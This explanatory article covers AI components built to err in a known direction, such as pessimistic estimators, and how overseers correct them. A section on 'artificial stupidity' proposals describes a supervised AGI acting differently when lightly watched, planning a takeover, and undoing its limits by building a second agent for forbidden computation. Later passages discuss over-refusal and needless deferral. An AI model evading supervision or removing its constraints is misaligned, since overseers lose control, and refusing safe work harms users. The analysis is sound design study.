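# Deliberately biased AI components and their correction downstream

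## What a deliberately biased component is

A deliberately biased component is a part of an AI system that its designers build to err in a known direction, expecting a later stage to allow for the error. The component might be an estimator that predicts how well a plan will go, a reward model that scores another model's behaviour, or a planner that picks actions. The later stage might be a line of code that adjusts a number, or a person who knows the number tends to be too low. The overseer is whoever or whatever receives the output, knows about the error and decides what to do.

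Engineers normally want accurate components, with good reason. The case for a deliberate error is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If overrating a dangerous plan does far more harm than underrating a good one, designers may prefer a component that tends to underrate plans, and rely on the overseer to correct its ratings. It is not obvious that this is ever safer than using an accurate component with an ordinary safety margin, because a perfect correction also removes whatever protection the error gave.

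### Bias, variance and calibration

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value, a narrower meaning than the everyday one of prejudice. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of error. His co-author Olivier Sibony gave the example of a kitchen renovation, which everyone expects to finish earlier than it does.

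If the work on the kitchen will take ten weeks and three friends guess six, seven and eight, their average guess is seven, so their bias is minus three weeks. Their variance, the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, is about 0.7. Three other friends guess four, ten and sixteen, so they have no bias but a variance of 24. The biased friends are still more accurate, because the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, which is about 9.7 for the first group and 24 for the second.

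Calibration is a property of stated probabilities. According to *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, about 80% of the cases to which a well-calibrated classifier assigns a probability near 0.8 are positive. Similarly, an estimator that gives a hundred plans a 70% chance of success is calibrated at that level if about seventy succeed. Calibration alone does not make an estimator useful. If 60% of all plans succeed, an estimator that always outputs 60% is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between plans.

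### An estimator that runs low

Suppose an estimator of a plan's chance of success starts out calibrated, and its designers then make it understate every chance by a fixed rule. They convert the probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), take the natural logarithm to get the log-odds, subtract 1, and convert back to a probability. A chance of 70% has odds of 2.33 and log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting 1 gives −0.15, which corresponds to 46%.

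| Original estimate | Log-odds | After subtracting 1 | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 70% | 0.85 | −0.15 | 46% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.60 | 97% |

Subtracting 1 from the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by about 2.72. This lowers the chance most in the middle of the scale and hardly at all near the ends, and it can never produce a chance below zero, as subtracting a flat 24 percentage points could. It also preserves the ranking of plans. The subtraction is reversible, so an overseer who sees 46%, converts it to log-odds and adds 1 gets 70% back, apart from rounding.

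Adding 1 recovers the estimator's original figure, which may be wrong. If the estimator was overconfident before the bias was introduced, the corrected figure will be overconfident too.

### The distortion, the record and the correction

Subtracting 1 is the distortion, a deliberate systematic error in a known direction, and adding 1 is the correction. The design also needs a written record of which way the component errs, by how much and on which outputs. This record is the easiest part to neglect. An overseer without it treats 46% as the true estimate and may reject a good plan. If two later stages each add 1 independently, the 70% plan is reported as 86%, and a design meant to be cautious ends up overrating the plan.

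People who calibrate instruments have long dealt with a version of this problem. *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to measurement uncertainty from NIST, the US standards institute, defines systematic error as the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements minus the true value. The correction is the negative of the estimated systematic error. According to the guide, this compensation can never be complete, because the systematic error can't be known perfectly. A designer who subtracts 1 by formula can correct for that subtraction exactly because they chose the number, but one who trains pessimism into a model has to estimate its size, as a laboratory would.

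Leaving errors in also goes against measurement practice. In *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997) strongly recommend correcting every known bias. They allow exceptions where correction costs too much, as in a factory whose position indicators all read about 0.5% high but stay within a 1% specification that satisfies the customer. In such cases they want the bias and its sign stated alongside the uncertainty, which is very nearly the record described above. However, the factory tolerates its error because correction is expensive, and a deliberate distortion needs a better justification than that.

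### Noise, incapacity and prejudice

An overseer can correct an error only if it has a direction and a roughly known size. Random noise has no direction, so if the estimator adds noise that averages zero to each log-odds, the overseer has nothing to subtract from any single figure and can only average over many.

Plain incapacity is harder to correct than deliberate bias. If a weak model cannot tell good plans from bad ones and gives both 50%, no downstream formula can recover the information needed to separate them. A deliberately distorted estimate still contains all the information in the original, on a shifted scale.

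Unwanted social bias does have a direction, and calls for more care. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly in treating any bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", a definition that makes many biases harmless. On this account, a bias is unacceptable when it misrepresents something, treats people unfairly, or breaks a valid rule of reasoning, unless the context excuses it. A deliberate distortion misrepresents something, and the record and the correction are meant to make that tolerable, but they don't address unfairness. For example, a lender's estimator that subtracts 1 from every applicant's log-odds of repaying is pessimistic, but one that subtracts 1 only for applicants from a certain district is unfair, even if the lender carefully records the subtraction.

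### Pessimism and timidity

A system can be cautious in its estimates or in its choices. Pessimism means estimating values too low or risks too high, while timidity means acting less, or deferring to people more, than the system's own estimates warrant.

Suppose the costs and benefits justify any plan with more than a 60% chance of success. A pessimistic system applies that cut-off but underestimates the log-odds of success by 1. A timid system estimates accurately but uses a cut-off of 80%. The two reject almost exactly the same plans, because the pessimistic system reports a true 80% chance as about 60%. An observer would have to read their estimates to tell them apart. For a plan with a 70% chance of success, the timid system reports 70%, while the pessimistic system reports a lower figure.

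In biology, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) draw a similar distinction in *The evolution of error* between biased beliefs and what they call cautious-action policies. A pedestrian may look carefully before crossing because an in-built fear of cars skews their judgment of the danger. Another may look just as carefully because they have learned how harmful a collision can be, without any false belief about how many cars there are.

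### Smoke alarms and speedometers

Smoke alarms are the standard illustration of useful error. As Johnson and colleagues explain, particles from burnt toast can produce much the same sensor reading as particles from a house fire. Only a very sensitive setting catches every real fire, so manufacturers accept alarms that go off too often, because a false alarm is briefly annoying while a missed fire may kill people. Someone in the household corrects the error by recognizing the smell of toast and opening a window.

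Ringing at toast is the right policy for a smoke alarm because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. An error arises only if the household treats every ring as proof of a fire. The alarm also gives little information. It either rings or doesn't, so nobody can tell from the ring how likely a fire is, and the person in the kitchen has to look for new evidence.

A speedometer is closer to the estimator, because it shows a number. *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a vehicle standard from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires that the speed on the dial never be less than the true speed. At the test speeds, it may exceed the true speed by at most 10% plus 4 km/h, so at a true 80 km/h the dial may show anything from 80 to 92. A perfectly accurate dial would pass, but a manufacturer whose instruments vary has to aim somewhat high to be sure that none reads low. The odometer, which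 measures distance travelled, may be off by 4% in either direction, so the one-sided rule for speed looks like a choice about which mistake drivers should be exposed to.

From the regulation, a driver can learn the direction of the speedometer's error and its maximum size, but not the actual error in a particular car. A driver who sees 114 can infer only that the true speed is between 100 and 114. A driver who assumes that the dial always reads 10% high, and speeds up to compensate, may break the limit in a car whose dial is exact.

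### Where the idea comes from

No single paper founded the subject. Statisticians have long accepted some bias to reduce variance. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed set of past records, lower the estimated value of actions that the records hardly cover. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that plans for the worst world it finds plausible. In *Why we need biased AI*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2022) proposed giving learning machines human cognitive biases, mainly to make them learn better, arguing that these biases are one way people cope with their own limits.

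*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed human error as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The aim was to keep such a system from becoming far more capable than its makers. The phrase "artificial stupidity" was already used for chatbots that make typing mistakes to pass as human, and game designers similarly made computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot.

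Much of their proposal concerns hardware. They would cap the system's processing speed and working memory, slow its decisions as the choices grow more complex, and treat more than 10 Gb of storage as unsafe, because that is enough to store most of Wikipedia. The weights of today's large language models take up many times that. In software, they would prevent the system from rewriting its own code, perhaps by encrypting it, and build in some of fourteen human biases. Status quo bias would make inaction attractive. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only the usual use of an object, would discourage hacking. The spotlight effect, by which people overestimate how many others are watching them, would make the system behave the same under light supervision as under heavy supervision.

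Trazzi and Yampolskiy tested none of the fourteen biases, and they warn that some can lead to irrational behaviour. Their entry on the planning fallacy shows how easy it is to choose a bias in the wrong direction. The planning fallacy is excessive optimism about one's own plans, as in the kitchen example. They expect it to stop an AGI from successfully planning a takeover. A system with this bias might fail at a takeover, but it would also be readier to try one. An estimator that understates its plans' chances of success would be less ready to try.

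Their design also keeps no record of the biases and has no later stage that removes them. The biases are there to keep the system weak. Their shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), keeps the hardware limits, drops the list of biases, and closes by calling for standardised data on human limits. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) still counts deliberate biases as part of the approach, which it contrasts with a rival school that would make AI systems safer by enhancing their abilities.

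In a forum discussion of *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, one reader objected that the scheme works only if every laboratory adopts it, and that each has a reason to make its own system slightly smarter. Someone replied on the paper's behalf that the limits serve as containment during safety testing, which is a much narrower claim.

A deeper objection is that a capable system could notice its built-in errors and undo them. Omohundro made the general argument in a lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), ten years before Trazzi and Yampolskiy's paper. An agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs loses resources by its own standards, for instance by accepting bets that are bound to cost it money. Competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a system able to inspect its own structure would look for all of them and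 have an incentive to remove any that were easy enough to fix. Omohundro thought barriers would not hold for long, because the system would treat them as problems to solve, for example by building a second agent to do the forbidden computation.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy partly answer this by arguing that a system held to human level would lack the skill to talk people into changing its code, but they concede that preventing self-improvement may be very difficult. Omohundro's argument concerns idealised agents with goals of their own, and it applies only where the error makes the agent lose something it values. An estimator that understates every plan's log-odds of success by the same amount still ranks the plans correctly. If the system uses the figures only for ranking, it loses nothing by the distortion and, on Omohundro's reasoning, has no motive to repair it.

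## Deciding whether a distortion that is later removed can help

The main objection to a deliberate distortion is that correcting it cancels it. If p is the component's original estimate, f the distortion and g the correction, the component outputs f(p) and the overseer computes g(f(p)). When g exactly reverses f, the result is p, so the overseer decides just as they would have with an undistorted component, and the designers have only added two steps that can go wrong. With the estimator that subtracts 1 from the log-odds, for example, 85% becomes 68%, and the correction turns it back into 85%.

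The argument has five premises. First, the overseer knows the distortion. Second, the distortion is reversible, so different estimates always produce different outputs. Third, the overseer always applies the exact correction, and applies it only once. Fourth, no person or system uses the distorted figure before it is corrected. Fifth, the component makes the same original estimate as it would have without the distortion.

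Making a distortion irreversible does not help the designer much. By a standard theorem of decision theory, someone who uses information well can never expect to do better with a scrambled version of a signal than with the original, whatever the decision, because they could always scramble the original themselves. So if a competent overseer receives every report and makes every decision, a distortion is either useless or harmful. It can help only if a choice is made before the correction, the correction is missing, the overseer withholds the correction until a check, or someone else sees the distorted figure.

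### Choices made before the correction

Many AI systems make choices as well as report numbers. A planner may compare several plans and report only the one it picks. If it compares distorted estimates, a later correction changes the reported number but not the choice.

Subtracting the same amount from every estimate preserves the ranking of plans, so it matters only when the planner compares a plan with something the distortion doesn't change, such as a fixed threshold. Suppose the planner asks a person whenever its estimate is below 80%. The 85% plan appears as 68%, so the planner asks. The person has still been asked even if someone later corrects the log to 85%.

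A distortion that affects some estimates more than others can also change how plans rank. Suppose plan A has an estimated 90% chance of success based on five past cases, and plan B has 85% based on five thousand. A penalty for thin data might lower A to 70% and B to 84%. The planner then picks B, and the overseer corrects B's estimate back to 85%. Without the penalty, the planner would have picked A. B is the better choice if top-ranked estimates based on little data tend to be too high, as they often are.

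*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a forum post, proposes training an agent entirely inside a world-model chosen by an adversary. A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions and what reward follows. The adversary picks the one that gives the agent the lowest rewards, among those that fit past observations almost as well as the best one does. An overseer could later convert the predicted rewards into realistic ones, but the agent would still behave as it had learned to.

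This reply works only if the distortion is larger where the original estimate is more likely to cause harm. Otherwise the distortion replaces good choices with bad ones. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes this problem in US cancer regulation, where agencies deliberately estimated risks high. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If a regulator bans B and people switch to A, more of them get cancer.

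Such a difference can arise unintentionally. If an assessor doubles every uncertain factor and the factors multiply together, the estimated risk is 32 times too high for a substance with five such factors, but only four times too high for a substance with two. The Environmental Protection Agency used results from the most sensitive species tested, which exaggerates risk more for substances tested on more species. A policy maker who knew the size of each exaggeration could divide it out, but according to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the agency's policy makers usually saw only the upper bound.

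A component that answers only yes or no also makes a choice before any correction. With a cut-off of 80%, a "yes" from an undistorted component means that the estimate is at least 80%. A "yes" from the pessimistic one means that the original estimate was at least 92%, which is more reassuring, although its "no" is less informative. Building on a 1985 model, Myers (1998) similarly argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that unexpected advice from a biased foreign policy adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser's could not. In a related result, *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information* (2020) finds that when sources report which of two events occurred, the receiver makes the fewest errors by choosing sources fully biased against the event that was more likely beforehand. These gains depend on the coarse report, because an overseer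 who receives the component's full estimate can apply any cut-off.

The distortion can also affect how much evidence the component collects, which violates the last premise. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models a principal who delegates a decision to an agent, where the agent bears the cost of finding out which option is better. An agent who starts out less certain than the principal investigates more, so the principal can gain by hiring one. In the running example, subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns 73% into 50%, and a component that investigates close calls would investigate that plan. But it also turns 50% into 27%, so the component might drop a plan it should have investigated. In the model, if the agent is too biased, its decisions follow its initial leaning so closely that the principal gains nothing from the information.

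### When the correction is missing

Even a correction that works perfectly may sometimes not be applied. The overseer may be asleep, or an engineer may have disconnected the later stage. The effect of the distortion then depends on what the system does with the uncorrected figure.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. If the granting mechanism breaks, it tends to refuse people who should get in, and they soon complain. In a system that admits everyone except those on a list, a mistake in the list may let an intruder in unnoticed.

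A pessimistic estimator with an action threshold of 80% can work in the same way. The table gives the lowest original estimate at which the system acts.

| What happens to the correction | Lowest original estimate for action | Plan originally at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Applied once | 80% | acts |
| Missing | 92% | waits |
| Applied twice | 60% | acts |

Waiting can be worse than acting. Suppose success gains 1 unit, failure loses 4 and waiting has a value of zero. Acting then breaks even at an 80% chance of success, because 0.80 × 1 equals 0.20 × 4. At 85%, acting has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 units. If the 85% estimate is right, a system that waits because nobody corrected the distorted figure gives up an expected 0.25 units.

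Waiting is better if the missing correction is a sign of worse conditions. Without an overseer, there may be nobody to stop a plan that is going wrong, so the loss from failure may be 11 units instead of 4. Acting on an 85% chance of success then has an expected value of 0.85 − 1.65 = −0.80. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds gives the right uncorrected behaviour when the loss from failure is about 2.72 times as large without the overseer. A designer could also raise the threshold to 92% whenever the overseer is absent, but the system would have to detect the absence, whereas the distortion makes it more cautious without any detection.

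The last row of the table shows the dangerous case. Engineers can cause the same result by replacing the pessimistic component with an undistorted one and forgetting to remove the correction. Either way, the system acts on plans with an original estimate as low as 60%, where the expected value of acting is 0.60 − 1.60 = −1 unit.

A written record does not guarantee that anyone applies the right correction. The specification for the ground software of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999, required metric units. As NASA (2009) recounts, the contractor delivered software that used English units, and checks did not catch the error. The navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of small thruster firings by a factor of 4.45. Several anomalies during the flight were signs of the problem, but the team did not recognise it. Nobody had chosen the direction of the error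 so that a missing conversion would be harmless.

### When waiting is the safe default

The calculation above assumed that waiting loses nothing. If waiting loses 2 units, acting on the 85% plan is still worth 0.25, but a missing correction now loses 2.25 units, nine times as much as before. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues more generally that every step, including inaction, creates some risk, so a strong rule against creating risks forbids inaction as well as action.

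For some systems, acting is the safer default. Suppose an alarm sounds when the estimated chance of fire reaches 10%. If the component subtracts 1 from the log-odds of fire, a chance of 20% becomes 8%, and the alarm stays silent unless the estimate is corrected. Here the designer should make the component overestimate the chance of fire instead. The right direction for the bias depends on whether acting or not acting does less harm when nobody corrects the estimate.

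Delay can also do harm that is hard to see. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, such as holding back a useful one. They think a desire to avoid blame makes this worse. A patient who gets sicker while waiting for a useful drug is harder to identify than one injured by an approved drug. An overseer who counts only the failures of plans that went ahead will make the same mistake.

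In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci explains that refusal seemed safe in 1975 because Saltzer and Schroeder were mostly concerned with access to information. A user who is refused more information keeps what they already had. Software now also controls physical objects, and refusing a person control can leave an object in a dangerous state. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack on a heating system's internet connection stopped the heaters from contacting their control system. The heaters rebooted repeatedly in failed attempts to reconnect, until the heating shut down. Residents spent a freezing week before someone disconnected the heaters by hand.

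Researchers who penalise AI agents for side effects have met the same difficulty. They often measure an agent's effects against what would have happened if it had done nothing. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but would probably cause a crash for an agent driving on a motorway. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that a baseline which assumes inaction from each step onward may lead agents to favour inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act".

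Too much pessimism would be a "graceful failure", as *Safety cases for Pessimism* claims, only if the system can safely wait. The claim is reasonable for a system that proposes research projects, because the projects can wait, but wrong for one that must keep a patient breathing. Before relying on waiting, a designer should check that the situation will stay acceptable in the meantime, that the opportunity will last, and that somebody will notice the delay.

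### Corrections that depend on a check

An overseer can also withhold the correction, keeping the component's low figure until a check shows that this particular plan should have a higher one.

Nuclear regulators in the United States have used a design of this kind for spent fuel. Spent fuel is generally less reactive than fresh fuel, but safety analyses for storage and transport casks traditionally treated all of it as fresh. This deliberate overestimate of reactivity limits how much fuel a cask may hold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interim Staff Guidance*, revised in 2012, sets out when an applicant may claim "burnup credit", an allowance for the lower reactivity.

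The credit covers only fuel types and conditions for which enough data exist. The operator can confirm the reactor's records by measuring every fuel assembly or a justified sample, and must then reduce the recorded burnup to allow for uncertainty. Alternatively, the applicant can show that a cask could not sustain a chain reaction after certain loading mistakes, including one in which at least half the assemblies are insufficiently used. The operator must also follow extra loading procedures.

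Newer cask designs came to depend on the correction, which is a warning for designers of AI systems. Burnup credit had begun as an allowance on top of a safe design. Manufacturers then moved from casks that held 24 assemblies or fewer to casks of similar size that held 32 or more, and they made room by removing some of the features that absorb neutrons. Without some burnup credit, analysts cannot show that such a cask is subcritical in plain water.

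A check helps because it provides new information. Of 100 plans rated 85% likely to succeed, 85 would succeed and 15 would fail. If each success gains 1 unit and each failure loses 4, carrying out all of them yields 85 − 60 = 25 units. If a check passes 80 of the good plans and 3 of the bad ones, carrying out only those 83 yields 80 − 12 = 68 units. An undistorted estimator with the same compulsory check would do equally well. The distortion helps only if someone might skip the check, because the plan's estimate then stays at 68% and the system waits. It gives no protection against very confident mistakes, because a plan that the estimator puts at 99% appears as 97% and goes ahead unchecked.

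*SafeCommit* (2026) applies the idea of earned permission to AI agents that rely on memory, without distorting any estimate. Its controller keeps a set of possibilities consistent with the agent's history and allows only actions certified safe for every possibility in the set. If no action qualifies, the agent makes the most useful enquiry it can. If no enquiry is worth making, it defers, escalates to someone else or abstains. When its budget runs out, it takes a conservative fallback, which the method still needs to be safe.

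Checks can also cause delays when too many are requested at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

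The cars' deference to people was timidity rather than pessimism, but systems waiting for a correction would queue in the same way. If twenty reviewers each clear two requests a minute and cars send fifty a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a reviewer. An emergency that increases the demand for checks may also reduce the capacity to perform them. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that a loss of all wireless communication would have cut the cars off from remote help entirely. Because cars halted in intersections and active lanes, Smith also wants the standard for automated vehicles to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and responded to the jams by giving the cars more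 information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

A designer can test in advance whether a system is waiting too much. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives AI agents pairs of scenarios with the same underlying goal. In one, the agent has a safe way to do what the user wants, and in the other it has none. Refusing or asking for authorisation can be right when there is no safe way, but an agent that has one should not refuse merely because some risk is present.

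### Protecting something in between

In some designs, the distortion protects someone from whoever sees the uncorrected figure. The clearest example is the survey method in Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965), for asking sensitive questions without learning any individual's answer. In one version, each person privately uses a spinner to determine whether they give the true answer, with probability p, or the opposite one.

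Take p = 3/4, and suppose that 20% of people would truthfully answer yes. Three quarters of them say yes, which is 15% of the sample. A quarter of the other 80% also say yes, which is another 20%. The survey therefore shows 35%. To recover the true share, the researcher subtracts 1 − p and divides by 2p − 1:

(0.35 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.20

The drawback is a less precise estimate. With n people, the variance of an ordinary survey with honest answers is 0.20 × 0.80 / n, or 0.16/n. The variance of the randomized survey is 0.35 × 0.65 / (0.50² × n), or 0.91/n, which is 5.7 times as large. With 1,000 people, the standard error rises from about 1.3 percentage points to 3.0.

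The randomized method's extra random error can be worth accepting because people may lie when an interviewer asks them directly. In this example, if everyone is honest under the randomized method, it has a lower average squared error than direct questioning once about 14% of the people who should answer yes to a direct question would answer no. With a larger sample, the randomized method is better at a lower rate of lying, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from lying. Warner stressed that the gain depends on how much cooperation the method achieves.

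The cancellation argument fails here because the correction works only for the whole group. The distortion is random for each person, and the researcher knows it only in aggregate. A "yes" raises the chance that a particular person's true answer is yes from 20% to 43%, and no correction formula can raise it further. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) gives the standard measure of this protection, ε, which here equals the natural logarithm of 3. This means either answer is at most three times as likely from a person with one true status as from a person with the other. *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (2013) proves that Warner's scheme, with a minor modification, achieves the best possible rate of convergence for this kind of privacy, so the extra variance is not just the result of a crude method.

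Subtracting 1 from every log-odds gives no such protection. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it for a single plan, and anyone who sees enough estimates and outcomes can work the rule out. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that security depend on a key that people can keep secret, not on attackers' ignorance of the design, and a fixed shift is a very weak key. To hide the true estimate of any one plan from an intermediate stage, the distortion has to include randomness that the stage has no access to, and the overseer has to rely on averages.

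### A test before building anything

A designer can apply four questions to a proposed distortion:

1. In what specific case would the system act differently from one with an undistorted component? The case may involve an early choice or a missing correction, but the designer should be able to describe it. If there is no such case, the distortion is useless.
2. Is the different action better? The answer needs rough figures for success, failure and waiting, including on a day when many copies of the system are waiting at once.
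3. What happens if someone applies the correction twice, or if an intermediate stage learns how to reverse the distortion?
4. Would an undistorted estimate with a higher threshold, or with a compulsory check, produce the same action? If so, the distortion needs some further advantage, such as working when the system cannot tell that its overseer is absent.

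## Choosing between a biased estimate and a cautious decision rule

The main alternative to a pessimistic component is to keep the estimate accurate and use a cautious rule for deciding when to act on it. To set that rule, a designer needs to know how many times worse it is to act wrongly than to miss a good opportunity.

Call that number z, and suppose a plan succeeds with probability p. If the system waits and the plan would have succeeded, it loses 1 unit of benefit. If it acts and the plan fails, it loses z units. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × z. Acting is the cheaper choice when

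p > (1 − p) × z, which is the same as p > z / (1 + z).

If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a missed one, the system should act only when the chance of success exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A ratio of 4 gives the 80% threshold used in the earlier examples. The threshold rises more slowly as the ratio, z, grows. Raising z from 1 to 2 adds 17 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than one, so even a rough estimate of z gives a designer roughly the right threshold.

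### When the two designs make the same decisions

The rule is to act when the odds, p / (1 − p), exceed z. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds divides the odds by 2.72, which has the same effect as raising z from 4 to 10.9, so the pessimistic estimator with an 80% threshold acts only on plans originally above 92%. An accurate estimator with a 92% threshold makes the same decision on every plan.

For a single yes-or-no decision with fixed stakes, a designer can replace any distortion that keeps estimates in the same order with a higher threshold. If f is the distortion and t the threshold, then f(p) exceeds t exactly when p exceeds the value that f maps to t. The threshold is usually the better choice because anyone can read it in one line of code and nobody has to correct the estimate before using it elsewhere.

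### Shared estimates and changing stakes

The two designs produce different results when several decisions use the same estimate. Suppose an estimator predicts the chance that a pump in a chemical plant will last the year. If the chance is above 80%, the engineers leave the pump alone. If it is below 20%, they replace the pump at once, which is dangerous while the plant is running. In between, they replace it at the next planned shutdown.

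Suppose a pump has a 35% chance of lasting until the shutdown, which is high enough to justify waiting until then to replace it. If the estimator subtracts 1 from the log-odds, it reports 17%, and the engineers start a dangerous replacement that the accurate figure does not justify. The biased estimate makes them more cautious about leaving the pump in place but less cautious about replacing it. With an accurate estimate, they can set the threshold for each decision based on its consequences.

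A threshold is also easier to adjust when the stakes change. Suppose engineers find a way to undo most of the damage from failed plans, and z falls from 10.9 to 2. They would need to lower the threshold from 92% to 67% with an accurate estimator, but from 80% to 42% with the pessimistic one. A 42% threshold looks reckless to anyone who does not know about the distortion. If nobody changes the threshold, the system turns down a plan with an 85% chance of success, although its expected value is now 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 units.

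### Compounding

Distortions also build up when someone combines several figures. If a plan has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 33%. A component that subtracts 1 from the log-odds of each step reports about 60% per step, which gives about 7% for the whole plan. An overseer who then adds 1 to the log-odds of the final figure gets only 18%. To recover 33%, they have to correct each step before multiplying.

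The effect can be much larger in risk assessment, where analysts often multiply uncertain quantities, such as how much of a chemical escapes, how much of it reaches drinking water and how much water people drink. Suppose there are five independent factors, each log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and all equally spread out. A cautious assessor sets each factor at its 95th percentile, which it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

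On the logarithmic scale, each of these values is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so their sum is 8.22 of those standard deviations above its median. However, the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 times that of one factor, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. Measured in standard deviations of the sum, the assessor's total is 8.22 / √5 = 3.68 above the median, near the 99.99th percentile. The true product would exceed it about once in 8,500 cases.

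| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 99.99 |
| 10 | 99.99999 |

If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, the assessor's figure is 243 times the median risk. The product's actual 95th percentile is about 12 times the median, so an assessor who wanted a 95% margin has overshot it by a factor of about 20.

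### What regulators learned

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose stacked assumptions Nichols and Zeckhauser had criticised, told its assessors to report central estimates of chemical risks alongside high-end ones. In 1997 it adopted a policy accepting probabilistic methods such as Monte Carlo simulation. In such a simulation, an assessor draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the results. The assessor therefore adds caution only once, at the end, and a policy maker can see how much there is. The policy covered estimates of people's exposure, but the agency left for further study estimates of how toxic a given dose is to humans.

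Nuclear regulators made a similar change. Rules issued in the United States in 1974 required analysts to make cautious assumptions when modeling an accident in which a reactor loses its coolant, such as adding 20% to the standard figures for heat from radioactive decay. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic models as an alternative, if analysts quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the safety limits.

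One common way to get a cautious estimate is to run the model 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the worst result. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the worst result is at least as bad as the 95th percentile.

Cautious inputs can even make the final answer less cautious. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives the example of a small leak in a reactor's cooling system. Assuming that the reactor was running at high power, which seems prudent, can raise the modelled level of the mixture of steam and water around the fuel. The calculated peak temperature of the fuel's cladding may then be too low.

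Both agencies remained cautious but let analysts move the caution from the inputs to the final comparison with a limit, where they could measure it. This worked because the analysts could describe the uncertainty in the inputs reasonably well. A designer who cannot do that has less reason to use this approach.

### Biased beliefs or biased behaviour

Evolutionary psychologists have long argued about the same choice. According to error management theory, when one kind of mistake is regularly more harmful than the other, natural selection favours minds that make the less harmful mistake more often. Haselton and Nettle's *The Paranoid Optimist* illustrates the theory with an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. It assumes that sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and that an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by moving away from a stick. If it loses 50 units by missing a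 snake, the animal should react as if to a snake even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times as well as it fits a snake. Because snakes are also rare, the chance of a snake is then only about 2%.

Haselton and Nettle conclude that many human biases may be useful features of the mind. One of their examples is that people underestimate how long the source of an approaching sound will take to reach them. Getting ready too early usually does little harm, but someone who gets ready too late may be hit.

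McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, replied that the animal does not need a false belief, because it can correctly judge the chance of a snake to be 2% and still move away. They derive the lowest chance at which a precaution is worthwhile as 1 / (1 + z), where z is now how many times worse missing the danger is than reacting to a false alarm. This is 1 minus z / (1 + z), because here acting is the safe choice. With z = 50, it gives the same threshold of about 2%.

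McKay and Efferson think Haselton and Nettle's account blurs belief and behaviour. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so by their definition any animal that moves away from a possible snake believes the snake is there. McKay and Efferson give the example of a winnower, a farm machine that has no beliefs and blows light chaff away from heavier wheat. If losing wheat is worse than leaving some chaff behind, the operator turns the blower down. The machine then makes more mistakes in total, but less serious ones.

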